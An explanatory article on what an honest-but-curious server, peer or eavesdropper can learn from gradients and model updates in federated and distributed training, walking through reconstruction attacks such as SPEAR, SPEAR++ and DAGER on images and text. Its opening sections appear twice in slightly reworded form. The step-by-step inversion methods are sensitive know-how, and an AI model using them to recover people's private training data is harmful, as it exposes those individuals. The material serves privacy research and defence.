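# What an honest-but-curious observer can learn from model updates in distributed, federated and online learning

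## Who can see what during training

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many people or organisations, without copying the data to a central store. Phones can improve a shared keyboard model using what their owners type, and hospitals can build a shared diagnostic model from records that stay in each hospital. Participants send gradients or model parameters instead of their data. Because these are computed from private data, a party that receives them may be able to infer information about that data.

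McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* and argued that it benefits privacy because an update can never contain more information than the raw data behind it, and will generally contain much less. This is correct, but it only sets an upper limit. Kairouz and colleagues (2019) add in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a survey of the field, that the basic scheme has no formal privacy guarantee. How much an update reveals depends on who reads it and what that reader already has.

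### One training step

A model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters, which are written together as $w$. Give the model an input $x$, such as a photograph, and it returns a prediction. A loss function $\ell(x, y; w)$ measures how far the prediction falls from the right answer $y$, the label. Training means lowering the average loss over $n$ examples:

$$f(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; w)$$

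The gradient $\nabla f(w)$ is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that one parameter grows. A training step moves every parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla f(w)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. In practice, each step uses only a small batch of the examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

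A gradient contains one number for each model parameter, however much data was used to compute it. One of the image classifiers that McMahan and colleagues trained had 1,663,370 parameters, so its gradient has 1,663,370 numbers whether the batch held one picture or a hundred. Each picture shows a handwritten digit and has 784 pixels.

### What leaves which machine

In FedSGD, the simplest form of federated training, a round starts when the server picks some clients at random and sends each of them the current parameters $w_t$. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ examples. It computes $g_k$, the gradient of the average loss over its own examples, and sends $g_k$ back. When all $K$ clients take part, the server then makes the step

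$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

and the next round begins. So parameters travel from the server to the clients, and one gradient travels back from each client.

Phones have slow and patchy connections, and FedSGD needs many rounds. FedAvg needs fewer because each client does more work before it reports. The client makes $E$ passes over its $n_k$ examples in batches of size $B$, which takes $E n_k / B$ steps. A phone with 600 examples, a batch size of 10 and five passes takes 300 steps. It then sends its new parameters to the server, which averages them across clients with the same weights as before. Some implementations send the change in the parameters instead, but this makes no difference to an observer at the server, which sent out $w_t$ and can calculate either one from the other. Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) note in *The Federation Strikes Back*, a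 survey of privacy attacks, that the server sees only where the client started and ended, not the steps in between. McMahan and colleagues adopted the scheme to save communication, and it needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than synchronised SGD. Any gain in privacy is a side effect.

Zhao and colleagues put the number of clients in a round at hundreds to thousands in the cross-device setting, where clients are phones or other small devices, and at five to ten in the cross-silo setting, where they are institutions such as hospitals.

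Peer-to-peer training has no server. *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning* (Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso, 2022) describes the standard protocol, D-PSGD. Every participant keeps its own copy of the model and has links to a few neighbours. In each round it takes one training step on a private batch, sends the resulting parameters to every neighbour, receives theirs, and replaces its copy with the average of theirs and its own. In a grid where everyone has four neighbours, each participant's individual update therefore reaches four others every round, whereas a client in federated learning receives only the average of everyone's updates. Unlike a federated server, the neighbours don't know the exact parameters the step started from, because each participant's copy is different.

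A model can be retrained repeatedly with all the data in one place. An operator trains a model on the data it has and releases it. When more data arrives, the operator trains again, either from the old parameters or from scratch on the enlarged set, and releases a second version. The gradients stay on the operator's machines, but anyone who holds two released versions can compare them. In online learning, the operator may release a new version after every small batch of new data.

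Training jobs are also commonly split across machines because they are too big for one. The machines send each other gradients or intermediate results of the calculation many times a second, which becomes a privacy concern when the machines have different owners.

### The honest-but-curious observer

An honest-but-curious observer follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn whatever it can from the messages it legitimately receives. In *Modelling and Automatically Analysing Privacy Properties for Honest-but-Curious Adversaries*, Paverd, Martin and Brown define such a party's view as the union of what it knew at the start, the messages it received, and everything it can deduce from those. A malicious party can also break the protocol in any way. For example, a malicious server might send out a doctored model that makes the clients' updates more revealing.

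The idea of an honest-but-curious observer comes from cryptography, from the study of how people who distrust each other can compute something together. In *How to Play any Mental Game* (1987), Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson distinguished "passive" adversaries, which they called a new notion, from the malicious ones their field already knew. In their example of an election, a passive adversary respects the majority's opinion and does not want to corrupt the tally, but would still like to find out who voted for whom. They showed that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, parties can compute any function of their secret inputs while revealing only the result, even if any number of them are passive adversaries. With malicious adversaries, this is possible only if they make up less than half of the parties. The term "honest but curious" appears in *A Randomness-Rounds Tradeoff in Private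 Computation* (Kushilevitz and Rosén, 1994); "semi-honest" and "passive" mean the same thing.

Security against a party that only reads the messages it receives is already hard to achieve, and protocols that achieve it often serve as the base for stronger ones. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) makes both points in reply to the objection that such a party hardly seems like an attacker. In *Secure Multi-Party Computation*, Goldreich (1998) first builds protocols for semi-honest parties, then adds machinery that forces malicious parties to behave semi-honestly. Evans and colleagues also consider the practical case of parties who act honestly now but cannot promise that nobody will break into their storage later.

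For training, two further reasons seem to me even more important. A malicious party can learn at least as much as a curious one, because it has all the same powers. And a party that only reads leaves no trace in the protocol for anyone to find.

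## Who can see what during training

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many people or organisations hold, without copying the data to a central store. Phones can improve a shared keyboard model using what their owners type, and hospitals can build a shared diagnostic model from records that stay in each hospital. Participants send gradients or model parameters instead of the data. Each participant computes these from private data, so a party that receives them may be able to infer information about that data.

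*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named federated learning and argued that it helps protect privacy, because an update can never contain more information than the raw data behind it and will generally contain much less. This is correct, but it only sets an upper limit on what an update can reveal. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, adds that the basic scheme has no formal privacy guarantee. How much an update reveals depends on who reads it and what that reader already has.

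### One training step

A model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters; the letter $w$ stands for all of them together. Give the model an input $x$, such as a photograph, and it returns a prediction. A loss function $\ell(x, y; w)$ measures how far the prediction falls from the right answer $y$, the label. Training means lowering the average loss over $n$ examples:

$$f(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; w)$$

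The gradient $\nabla f(w)$ is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that one parameter grows. A training step moves every parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla f(w)$$

Here $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. In practice each step uses only a small batch of the examples, and the method is then called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

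A gradient contains one number for each model parameter, regardless of how much data it was computed from. One of the image classifiers that McMahan and colleagues trained had 1,663,370 parameters, so its gradient has 1,663,370 numbers whether the batch held one picture or a hundred. Each picture shows a handwritten digit and has only 784 pixels.

### What leaves which machine

In FedSGD, the simplest form of federated training, a round starts when the server picks some clients at random and sends each of them the current parameters $w_t$. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ examples. It computes $g_k$, the gradient of the average loss over its own examples, and sends $g_k$ back. When all $K$ clients take part, the server then makes the step

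$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

and the next round begins. So parameters travel from the server to the clients, and one gradient travels back from each client.

Phones have slow and patchy connections, and FedSGD needs many rounds of communication. FedAvg reduces the number of rounds by having each client do more training before it sends an update. The client makes $E$ passes over its data in batches of size $B$, which takes $E n_k / B$ steps. A phone with 600 examples, a batch size of 10 and five passes takes 300 steps. It then sends its new parameters to the server, which averages them across clients with the same weights $n_k/n$. Some implementations send the change in the parameters instead, but an observer at the server can learn the same things from either, since the server sent out $w_t$ and can subtract it. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and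 colleagues, 2024), a survey of privacy attacks, notes that the server sees only the client's starting and final parameters, not the steps in between. McMahan and colleagues adopted FedAvg to reduce communication (it needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than synchronised SGD), so any gain in privacy is a side effect.

Zhao and colleagues put the number of clients in a round at hundreds to thousands when the clients are phones or other small devices (the cross-device setting), and at five to ten when they are institutions such as hospitals (the cross-silo setting).

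Peer-to-peer training has no server. Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, describe a representative protocol, D-PSGD, in which every participant keeps its own copy of the model and has links to a few neighbours. In each round, a participant takes one training step on a private batch, sends the resulting parameters to every neighbour, receives theirs, and replaces its copy with the average of these and its own. If a participant has four neighbours, four others receive its individual update in every round, whereas a client in federated learning receives only the average of everyone's updates. Unlike a federated server, the neighbours don't know the exact starting point of the step, because copies differ between participants.

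A model can be retrained repeatedly with all the data in one place. An operator trains a model on the data it has and releases it. When more data arrives, the operator trains again, either from the old parameters or from scratch on the enlarged set, and releases a second version. The gradients stay on the operator's machines, but anyone who holds two released versions can compare them. In online learning, the operator may release a new version after every small batch of new data.

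A training job too big for one machine is also split across several, which exchange gradients or intermediate results of the calculation at every step. This exchange matters for privacy when the machines have different owners.

### The honest-but-curious observer

An honest-but-curious observer follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn whatever it can from the messages it legitimately receives. In *Modelling and Automatically Analysing Privacy Properties for Honest-but-Curious Adversaries*, Paverd, Martin and Brown define such a party's view as the union of what it knew at the start, the messages it received, and everything it can deduce. A malicious party can also break the protocol in any way. For example, a malicious server might send clients a doctored model that makes their updates more revealing.

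The idea of an honest-but-curious observer comes from cryptography, in the study of how people who distrust each other can compute something together. In *How to Play any Mental Game* (1987), Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson distinguished "passive" adversaries, which they called a new notion, from the malicious ones already studied in their field. In their example of an election, a passive adversary doesn't want to corrupt the tally but would still like to know who voted for whom. They showed that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, parties can compute any function of their secret inputs while revealing only the result. This works with any number of passive adversaries, but with malicious ones only if they make up less than half of the parties. The term "honest but curious" appears in Kushilevitz and Rosén's *A Randomness-Rounds Tradeoff in Private Computation* (1994); "semi-honest"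 and "passive" mean the same thing.

*A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) argues that security against semi-honest parties is already hard to achieve, even though a party that follows the protocol and only reads the messages it receives hardly seems like an attacker. It adds that protocols with this security often serve as the base for stronger ones. In *Secure Multi-Party Computation* (1998), Goldreich first builds protocols for semi-honest parties, then adds machinery that forces malicious parties to behave semi-honestly. Evans and colleagues also consider the practical case of parties that act honestly today but cannot promise that nobody will break into their storage later.

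For model training, there are two reasons to start with the honest-but-curious observer. A malicious party can do everything a curious one can, so it can learn at least as much. And a party that only reads the updates can't be detected from its behavior in the protocol.

Researchers disagree about how realistic the honest-but-curious assumption is. Paverd and colleagues had in mind an energy supplier that collects smart meter readings. Regulation, audits and concern for its reputation keep it from cheating but not from looking at the data. *TIGER* (2026), a work on recovering text from gradients, treats the honest-but-curious server as the realistic setting, partly because clients who audit the model may catch a server that tampers with it. *Dealing Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks by type of attacker, describes malicious servers and clients as realistic. How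 realistic the assumption is depends heavily on whether clients inspect what they receive, which a hospital's engineers might do but a phone's owner almost certainly does not.

Authors also use the term "honest-but-curious" loosely. *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (2024) allows a curious party to tap the link between a client and the server, which Paverd and colleagues rule out. *SoK: Verifiable Cross-Silo FL* (2024) adds a separate category, the forger, who may submit false data but otherwise follows the rules. The term fits least well in *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), where the server counts as honest-but-curious but prescribes the model's architecture, including extra trainable components that make the clients' data easier to recover. The server hides nothing in the model and doesn't change the clients' training procedure, but it is honest only in a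 limited sense because it sets the rules to help it learn about their data.

### What the observer has to work with

Honest-but-curious observers may differ greatly in what they can infer, depending on several settings that vary more or less independently. The most obvious is the observer's position. The table extends one by Kairouz and colleagues with rows for peers, machines that share a job, and eavesdroppers.

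| Position | What arrives there | Individual updates? | Which models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Every participating client's update, in every round | Yes, unless secure aggregation hides them | Every round's |
| Client | The shared model | No, only their combined effect | Those of the rounds it joins |
| Peer | Its neighbours' parameters after each local step | Yes, its neighbours' | Its own copy and its neighbours' updated ones |
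| Machine in a divided job | Gradients or intermediate results from other machines | Depends on how the job is split | All of the model, or its own part |
| Network eavesdropper | Whatever crosses the links it taps | Yes, unless the links use encryption | Those that cross the links |
| Engineer or analyst | Outputs of training, perhaps from several runs with different settings | No | Depends on what the operator lets out |
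| User of released models | The model itself, or only its answers | No | The final one, or successive snapshots |

Cryptography can limit an observer to sums of updates without changing anyone's position in the system. Secure aggregation is a protocol that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates but not any individual update. At its core, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the masks cancel when the server sums what it receives. Two clients with updates 3 and 5 and a mask of 40 would send 43 and −35, and the server would learn only that the total is 8.

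Observers also differ in how much of the training they see. McMahan and colleagues wrote that updates can and should be ephemeral, since the server has no reason to keep them once it has applied them. An honest-but-curious server keeps them anyway, and can compare one client's updates across many rounds. At the other extreme, an observer sees only the final model and none of the intermediate ones. Theorists call this assumption the hidden-state model.

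The observer may also have auxiliary knowledge beyond what it sees during training. It usually knows the model's structure, the loss and the training algorithm, but other assumptions differ widely. The attacker in *DECIFR* (2026), which targets chip designs, has no data resembling the victim's and does not know the clients' learning rate, but it has a reference library of standard circuit cells. Other observers might have photographs similar to the victim's, a list of possible labels or a language model.

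Finally, parties can collude by pooling what they see. If the server knows the sum of all updates and every client but one shares its own update with the server, subtraction reveals the last one, whatever cryptography produced the sum. *Aggregation Service for Federated Learning* (2022) sets this case aside as extreme and hardly realistic because the clients are so many and so scattered. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) at first assumes that the server does not collude, because large, heavily regulated organisations tend to run such servers, but then extends its analysis to a coalition of the server and all clients but one. The case does look far-fetched among thousands of phones, but among five hospitals it would require only four to collude with the server.

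### What the observer wants, and how to score it

The possible goals differ in how much they ask for:

- Reconstruction recovers the training examples themselves, or close approximations. When the raw material is an update, this is gradient inversion.
- Membership inference decides whether a given record, say one patient's file, was in the training data.
- Property inference extracts a fact that the model was never meant to learn, either about one person (a missing attribute in a known record) or about a whole dataset.
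- Label inference finds out which answers or categories a batch contained.
- Source inference asks whose data it was. A server usually knows who sent each update, although McMahan and colleagues observe that averaging does not need the sender's identity and that clients could report through an anonymising network.

*Threats to Federated Learning* (2020) adds a vaguer goal, inferring class representatives, which are typical examples of a category that need not match any real record. For training with a server, it lists the server as the only party that can try to recover actual inputs and labels, but lists both the server and participants as able to try to infer membership and properties.

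Researchers score a reconstruction by comparing it with the original. For images, the traditional measures compare pixels or local structure. Shi and colleagues warn that these can miss leaks that matter, because a noisy picture scores badly even if the face in it is easy to see. Newer measures compare a neural network's representations of the images, or count how often the original is the real image closest to the reconstruction. For text, the usual scores count overlapping words or word fragments. Shi and colleagues also note that the field generally calls an attack successful if it recovers at least one image from the batch, so a reported success may mean that the attack recovered only one image in a hundred.

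Membership inference looks easier to score, since each answer is right or wrong. Pasquini and colleagues use average accuracy over equal numbers of members and non-members, minus the 50% expected from random guessing. That works for their comparison of two protocols under the same low-compute attack, but it is misleading as a measure of harm.

Suppose two attacks are each tested on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. The first identifies ten members with certainty and guesses at random for everybody else. It is right about 1,005 times in 2,000, an accuracy of 50.25%, which is barely better than chance even though the attack has revealed for certain that ten people are members. The second flags 600 of the members and 400 of the non-members. Its accuracy is 60%, but two in five of the people it flags are not members. Its flags would be far less reliable in practice, because members are usually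 rare. Among a million people of whom 1,000 are members, it would flag 600 members and 399,600 non-members.

A better measure is the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of members the attack finds when it may wrongly flag only a small share of non-members, such as 0.1%. The attack that is sure about ten people finds at least 1% of members. The attack with 60% accuracy finds about 0.15%, because it cannot tell its correct flags from its wrong ones and has to drop nearly all of them. Researchers still report plain accuracy. The table of inference attacks in the survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) lists it for attribute and label inference, mostly on two small-image benchmarks.

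Differential privacy puts a limit on such inferences whatever method the attacker uses. A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data, and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy; many versions also allow a small probability of exceeding the bound. The randomness comes from added noise, which DP-SGD, the usual way of training under this guarantee, applies at every step. Now let $S$ be the outputs that lead an attacker to answer "member". The true-positive rate can then be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false-positive rate, so with $\varepsilon = 1$ an attacker who may wrongly accuse 0.1% of non-members finds no more than about 0.27% of members. "Output" here has to mean everything that the observer in question sees. As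 Kairouz and colleagues point out, one system can offer a certain $\varepsilon$ against the server's administrator and a smaller one against the analysts who see only its results.

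## How a gradient encodes the data behind it

For the most common kind of neural-network layer, an observer can recover a single example exactly from its gradient by division. When a client computes its gradient on several examples, the gradient mixes them, but the structure of the mixture often lets the observer separate them. The clearest case is FedSGD with an honest-but-curious server, which knows the parameters it sent out and receives one client's exact gradient.

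### One example

A fully connected layer turns a list of $n$ input numbers into a list of $m$ outputs:

$$z = Wx + b$$

Unit $j$ of the layer has its own row of weights in the matrix $W$ and its own bias $b_j$, so its output is $z_j = W_{j1}x_1 + \dots + W_{jn}x_n + b_j$. In the first layer of a network, $x$ is the training example itself, such as the pixels of a photograph.

To find the gradient, the client's software first works out how fast the loss rises as each output grows. This rate, $\delta_j = \partial \ell / \partial z_j$, is the unit's error signal. If the weight $W_{jk}$ grows by a tiny amount $h$, the output $z_j$ grows by $h x_k$ and the loss by $\delta_j x_k h$. If the bias $b_j$ grows by $h$, the output grows by $h$ and the loss by $\delta_j h$. So

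$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{jk}} = \delta_j x_k, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_j} = \delta_j$$

Row $j$ of the weight gradient is the input $x$ multiplied by $\delta_j$, and entry $j$ of the bias gradient is $\delta_j$ alone. Dividing the row by that entry gives $x$.

Take an input $x = (2, -1, 3)$ and two units with error signals $\delta = (0.5, -0.2)$. The client sends

$$\nabla_W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & 1.5 \\ -0.4 & 0.2 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \nabla_b = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ -0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

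The server divides the first row by 0.5 and the second by $-0.2$, and gets $(2, -1, 3)$ both times. One unit with a non-zero error signal is enough to recover the input. *Minimal Model Structure Analysis for Input Reconstruction in Federated Learning* (2020) shows that a fully connected network with a single hidden unit reveals its input, however deep the network is.

Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, were early to point out that gradients can leak local data to an honest-but-curious server. They proposed encrypting updates so that the server can add them up without decrypting them. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, then proved that dividing a neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient returns the input of any fully connected layer with a bias, whatever comes before or after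 that layer.

When a layer has no bias, the rows of its gradient are still multiples of its input, but the server lacks the multipliers. It can get them from a later layer that has a bias, provided that only fully connected layers come before that later layer. The later layer's bias gradient is its error signal $\delta$, and dividing the rows of its weight gradient by the matching entries of $\delta$ gives its input, which is the earlier layer's output. The server knows the weights $W$ between the two layers, so it can compute $W^\top \delta$, the rate at which the loss changes with that output. From this it gets the earlier layer's error signals, which are the missing multipliers, and divides by them to recover the earlier layer's input.

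Image classifiers usually begin with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, and have a fully connected layer only at the end. In these models, the division recovers only the features that reach the last layer, and the observer still has to reconstruct the picture from them.

### Several examples

The loss of a batch is an average over its $B$ examples. Write $\delta^{(i)}$ for the error signals of example $i$, with the factor $1/B$ already included. The contributions of the examples then simply add up:

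$$\nabla_W = \sum_{i=1}^{B} \delta^{(i)} x^{(i)\top}, \qquad \nabla_b = \sum_{i=1}^{B} \delta^{(i)}$$

Dividing a row by its bias entry now gives a weighted mixture of the inputs. Bouros and Liavas (2026) point out in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* that the weights always sum to one, though some may be negative.

Suppose the batch also contains a second input, $(0, 4, 1)$, with error signals $(0.3, 0)$. The first row becomes $(1, 0.7, 1.8)$ and its bias entry becomes 0.8. Dividing the row by the bias entry gives $(1.25, 0.875, 2.25)$, which is 62.5% of the first input plus 37.5% of the second. If the second input's first error signal were $-0.3$ instead, the inputs' coefficients would be 2.5 and $-1.5$, and the quotient $(5, -8.5, 6)$ would look like neither input.

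The second input contributed nothing to the second row, so that row still gives $(2, -1, 3)$ exactly. Zero contributions like this are common because many networks pass each output through ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If a unit's output is negative for some example, small changes to its weights don't affect the loss, so its error signal for that example is zero. The unit fires only for examples that give it a positive output. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) describes how a unit that fires for one input exposes that input, while a unit that fires for several exposes a combination of them.

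An observer can't count on this in larger batches. Suppose each unit has about a one-half chance of firing for each example, independently, as is roughly true at the start of training. The chance that a unit fires for exactly one example out of $B$ is then $B/2^B$. In a batch of four, that is one unit in four, so the observer is almost certain to find clean copies. In a batch of 20, it is one unit in about 52,000, so a layer of 2,000 units will usually have no such unit.

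### Undoing the mixture

The whole weight gradient of a batch is a product of two matrices,

$$\nabla_W = D X^\top$$

where the $B$ columns of $X$ are the inputs and the $B$ columns of $D$ are their error signals. Every row of the gradient is therefore a combination of the same $B$ inputs, however many units the layer has. In the language of linear algebra, the rank of the gradient (the number of independent directions among its rows) is at most $B$. When the layer is wide enough, the inputs and signals are independent, and nobody has added noise, the rank equals $B$, so the server can read off the size of the batch, as Bouros and Liavas note.

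It can also compute the subspace that contains all the inputs, which leaves much less to find out. Take 20 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, with 3,072 numbers each, or 61,440 in total. Standard software will split the gradient into some product $LR$, where $L$ has 20 columns and $R$ has 20 rows. This is usually not the true split, but the two differ only by an invertible 20-by-20 matrix $Q$:

$$D = LQ, \qquad X^\top = Q^{-1}R$$

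The server has 400 numbers left to find.

Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues (2024), in *SPEAR*, found them using the zeros that ReLU leaves behind. About half the entries of $D$ are zero. A correct column $q$ of $Q$ makes $Lq$ equal to a column of $D$, so half of it vanishes. A wrong $q$ mixes several columns of $D$, whose zeros fall in different places, and almost nothing vanishes. Their attack proceeds in four steps:

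1. Pick $B-1$ rows of $L$ at random and compute the direction $q$ that gives zero on all of them. If one example happened not to fire any of the corresponding units, $q$ is that example's column of $Q$, up to scale.
2. Keep $q$ only if $Lq$ has enough zeros. For a layer of 400 units, a threshold of 39.5% rejects a correct direction less than once in 100,000 times.
3. From the surviving candidates, choose the $B$ directions whose zeros best match the pattern that the reconstructed inputs would produce when run through the layer's known weights.
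4. Use the bias gradient, which is the sum of the columns of $D$, to set the scale of each direction.

The attack recovers the batch itself, in no particular order, without labels or any knowledge of what the data look like. It recovered 99% of batches of 20 images up to numerical error, at sizes up to 720 by 720 pixels, in under three minutes per batch. Earlier attacks by a passive observer had recovered only single examples exactly, and researchers had assumed that larger batches made exact recovery impossible.

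Its weakness is the first step. The chance that random rows meet the condition is roughly $B/2^{B-1}$, so the number of tries grows exponentially with batch size. A batch of 16 takes about 180,000 on average. In a layer of 200 units, the success rate fell from 99% at 20 images to 63% at 24, because many batches needed more than the limit of two billion tries. The gradient still determined the images in these cases, but the search was too slow. Dimitrov and colleagues showed this by taking hints about the likely zeros from an approximate reconstruction, which let them recover six out of ten batches of 100 images. In his thesis, *Testing Federated Learning Privacy Through Gradient Leakage Attacks* (2025), Dimitrov presents the analysis as a theoretical explanation of why earlier attacks that search for matching data succeeded.

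*SPEAR++* (2025) removed most of this obstacle. It starts from a random direction $q$ instead of drawing rows at random, then adjusts $q$ step by step to shrink the sum of the absolute values in $Lq$, which pushes many of them to zero. This problem is known as dictionary learning, and the running time grows polynomially with the batch size. With 4,000 units, the method recovered every test batch of 150 images, and 77% of batches of 210 using the optimiser that did better at that size. The width of the layer now limits the method. At 1,000 units it recovered all batches of 65 but only 41% of batches of 100, and at 200 units it began to fail at batches of around 25.

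FedAvg also preserves this structure, because the gradient at each local step is a combination of the client's own inputs, and so is the total change the client sends. In one test of *SPEAR++*, each client held 150 images and made 15 passes over them in batches of 30, for a total of 75 steps. The attack recovered a good likeness of the images in 92% of cases, though not always pixel for pixel.

Both attacks depend on ReLU. Bouros and Liavas use only the subspace, as an extra constraint when searching for data that match the update. Because they don't rely on the zeros, their method also applies to networks with other activation functions.

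### Labels

The last layer of a classifier has one unit per class, and softmax turns the units' outputs into a probability $p_c$ for each class $c$. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the error signal for class $c$ is $p_c - y_c$, where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. If a model gives a picture of a cat the probabilities 0.2 for cat, 0.7 for dog and 0.1 for horse, the signals are $-0.8$, 0.7 and 0.1. Only the correct class ever has a negative signal. These signals are also the layer's bias gradient, so when the gradient comes from a single example, the server can identify the label from the negative entry.

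For a batch, the entry for class $c$ is the average of $p_c$ over the batch minus the share of examples with label $c$. A server that can estimate the average can therefore calculate the share. For example, an untrained model with ten classes gives each a probability of about 0.1. If the entry for one class is $-0.15$ and the batch has 20 examples, the share is about $0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25$, so five examples have that label.

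Labels also help to separate the examples. In a model with 1,000 classes, early in training, consider a batch of eight examples with different labels. In the row for class $c$, the example with that label has a signal proportional to $-0.999$, and the other seven have 0.001 each. After division, the labelled example has a weight of about 1.007 and each of the others about $-0.001$, so the result is nearly a copy of the labelled example's features. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) uses this kind of division in the last layer to reconstruct images from small batches. The method works best when no two examples share a label, since the row for a shared label gives the average of those examples.

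### Words

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It first looks up each token in an embedding table, which has one row of $d$ numbers for every token in the vocabulary, where $d$ is the model's hidden dimension. If the client's text doesn't contain a token, that token's row has no effect on the loss at this stage, so its gradient is zero. The non-zero rows show which tokens the client used, as Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a batch of a few hundred tokens leaves over 99% of the rows at zero. The non-zero rows don't reveal the order of the tokens, but learning that a batch contains both a name and a diagnosis may be harmful enough.

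Many models use a single table both to look up the input tokens and to score every token as a possible next word. These tied embeddings make it harder to tell from the gradient which tokens were in the text. Softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, so every row of the table receives a gradient through the output, whether or not its token occurred. Shrikanth and colleagues take the rows with the largest gradients and solve for how much each contributed as an input. This finds most of the real tokens but also includes some false ones.

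When a model trains on next-word prediction, the output layer's gradient also contains information about the text. It has a row for each token, which is a sum over all positions in the text. Each position contributes the model's hidden state, its internal summary of the text so far, multiplied by $p - y$ for that token. This multiplier is close to $-1$ where the token came next and the model did not expect it, and is usually a small positive number where the token did not come next. If the text contains "the patient has diabetes" and the model did not expect "diabetes", the row for "diabetes" has a large component along the hidden state for "the patient has". An observer who suspects that phrase can run "the patient has" through the model and check whether the resulting hidden state aligns with the row.

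### Testing words against the gradient

These signals give the observer a list of words and some hints about their order. *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) showed that a passive server can often recover the complete text exactly, without using the gradient of the embedding table.

Their attack targets the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Its attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, begin by multiplying each token's vector by a weight matrix. This is a linear layer, so each column of its gradient is again a weighted sum of the token vectors in the batch. Attention layers don't produce the zeros that SPEAR relies on. But text, unlike images, is made of tokens from a finite list. The server has the vocabulary and the embedding table, so it can compute the vector for every token and test whether that vector lies in the subspace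 that the gradient's columns span.

For example, suppose $d = 3$ and the client's two tokens have the vectors $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$. Their linear combinations form a plane in which the third coordinate is the sum of the first two. A token with the vector $(1, 1, 0)$ is not on this plane, so the server rules it out. In a real model, the subspace might have 400 dimensions out of 768, and the chance that an unrelated vector falls inside it is practically zero. Since computers round numbers, the test accepts any vector whose distance from the subspace is below a small threshold.

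DAGER applies the test twice. At the first attention layer, it checks every token at every position, which produces a short list of candidates. At the second layer, each token's vector also depends on the words before it, so the attack builds sentences left to right. It extends each partial sentence with every candidate token and keeps the extensions whose vectors pass the test. In a batch of 32 sequences with 391 tokens, the first check cut GPT-2's 50,000 possible opening tokens to fewer than 300, and the second left only the 32 correct ones.

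The left-to-right method works on decoder models such as GPT-2 because a token's vector never depends on later words. In encoder models such as BERT, the vector depends on the whole sentence, so the attack has to try complete sentences. On BERT, the attack recovered batches of one or two sentences almost perfectly, but it found only 37% of the words in batches of eight film-review sentences.

### The token limit

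The span test works only when the subspace is smaller than the space around it. Each independent token vector adds one dimension to the subspace, so the test stops working once the number of independent vectors reaches the hidden dimension $d$. In the three-dimensional example, a third independent token vector would make the subspace fill the entire space, and every word in the vocabulary would pass. Petrov and colleagues compared GPT-2, where $d$ is 768, with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMa-2, where it is 4,096. The table shows the percentage of words recovered from film-review sentences.

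| Sentences in the batch | GPT-2 | LLaMa-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 32 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 2.8 | 97.9 |
| 128 | 0.0 | 99.7 |

The larger model leaks more because it takes more tokens to fill its $d$ dimensions. The limit depends on the total number of tokens, however many sentences they form, and the attack also recovered a single 512-token legal document from GPT-2's gradients without an error. Rounding errors can make the subspace appear full just below the limit, so the attack caps it at $d - 20$ dimensions. With this cap, recovery stayed almost perfect very close to the limit and degraded gradually on some datasets.

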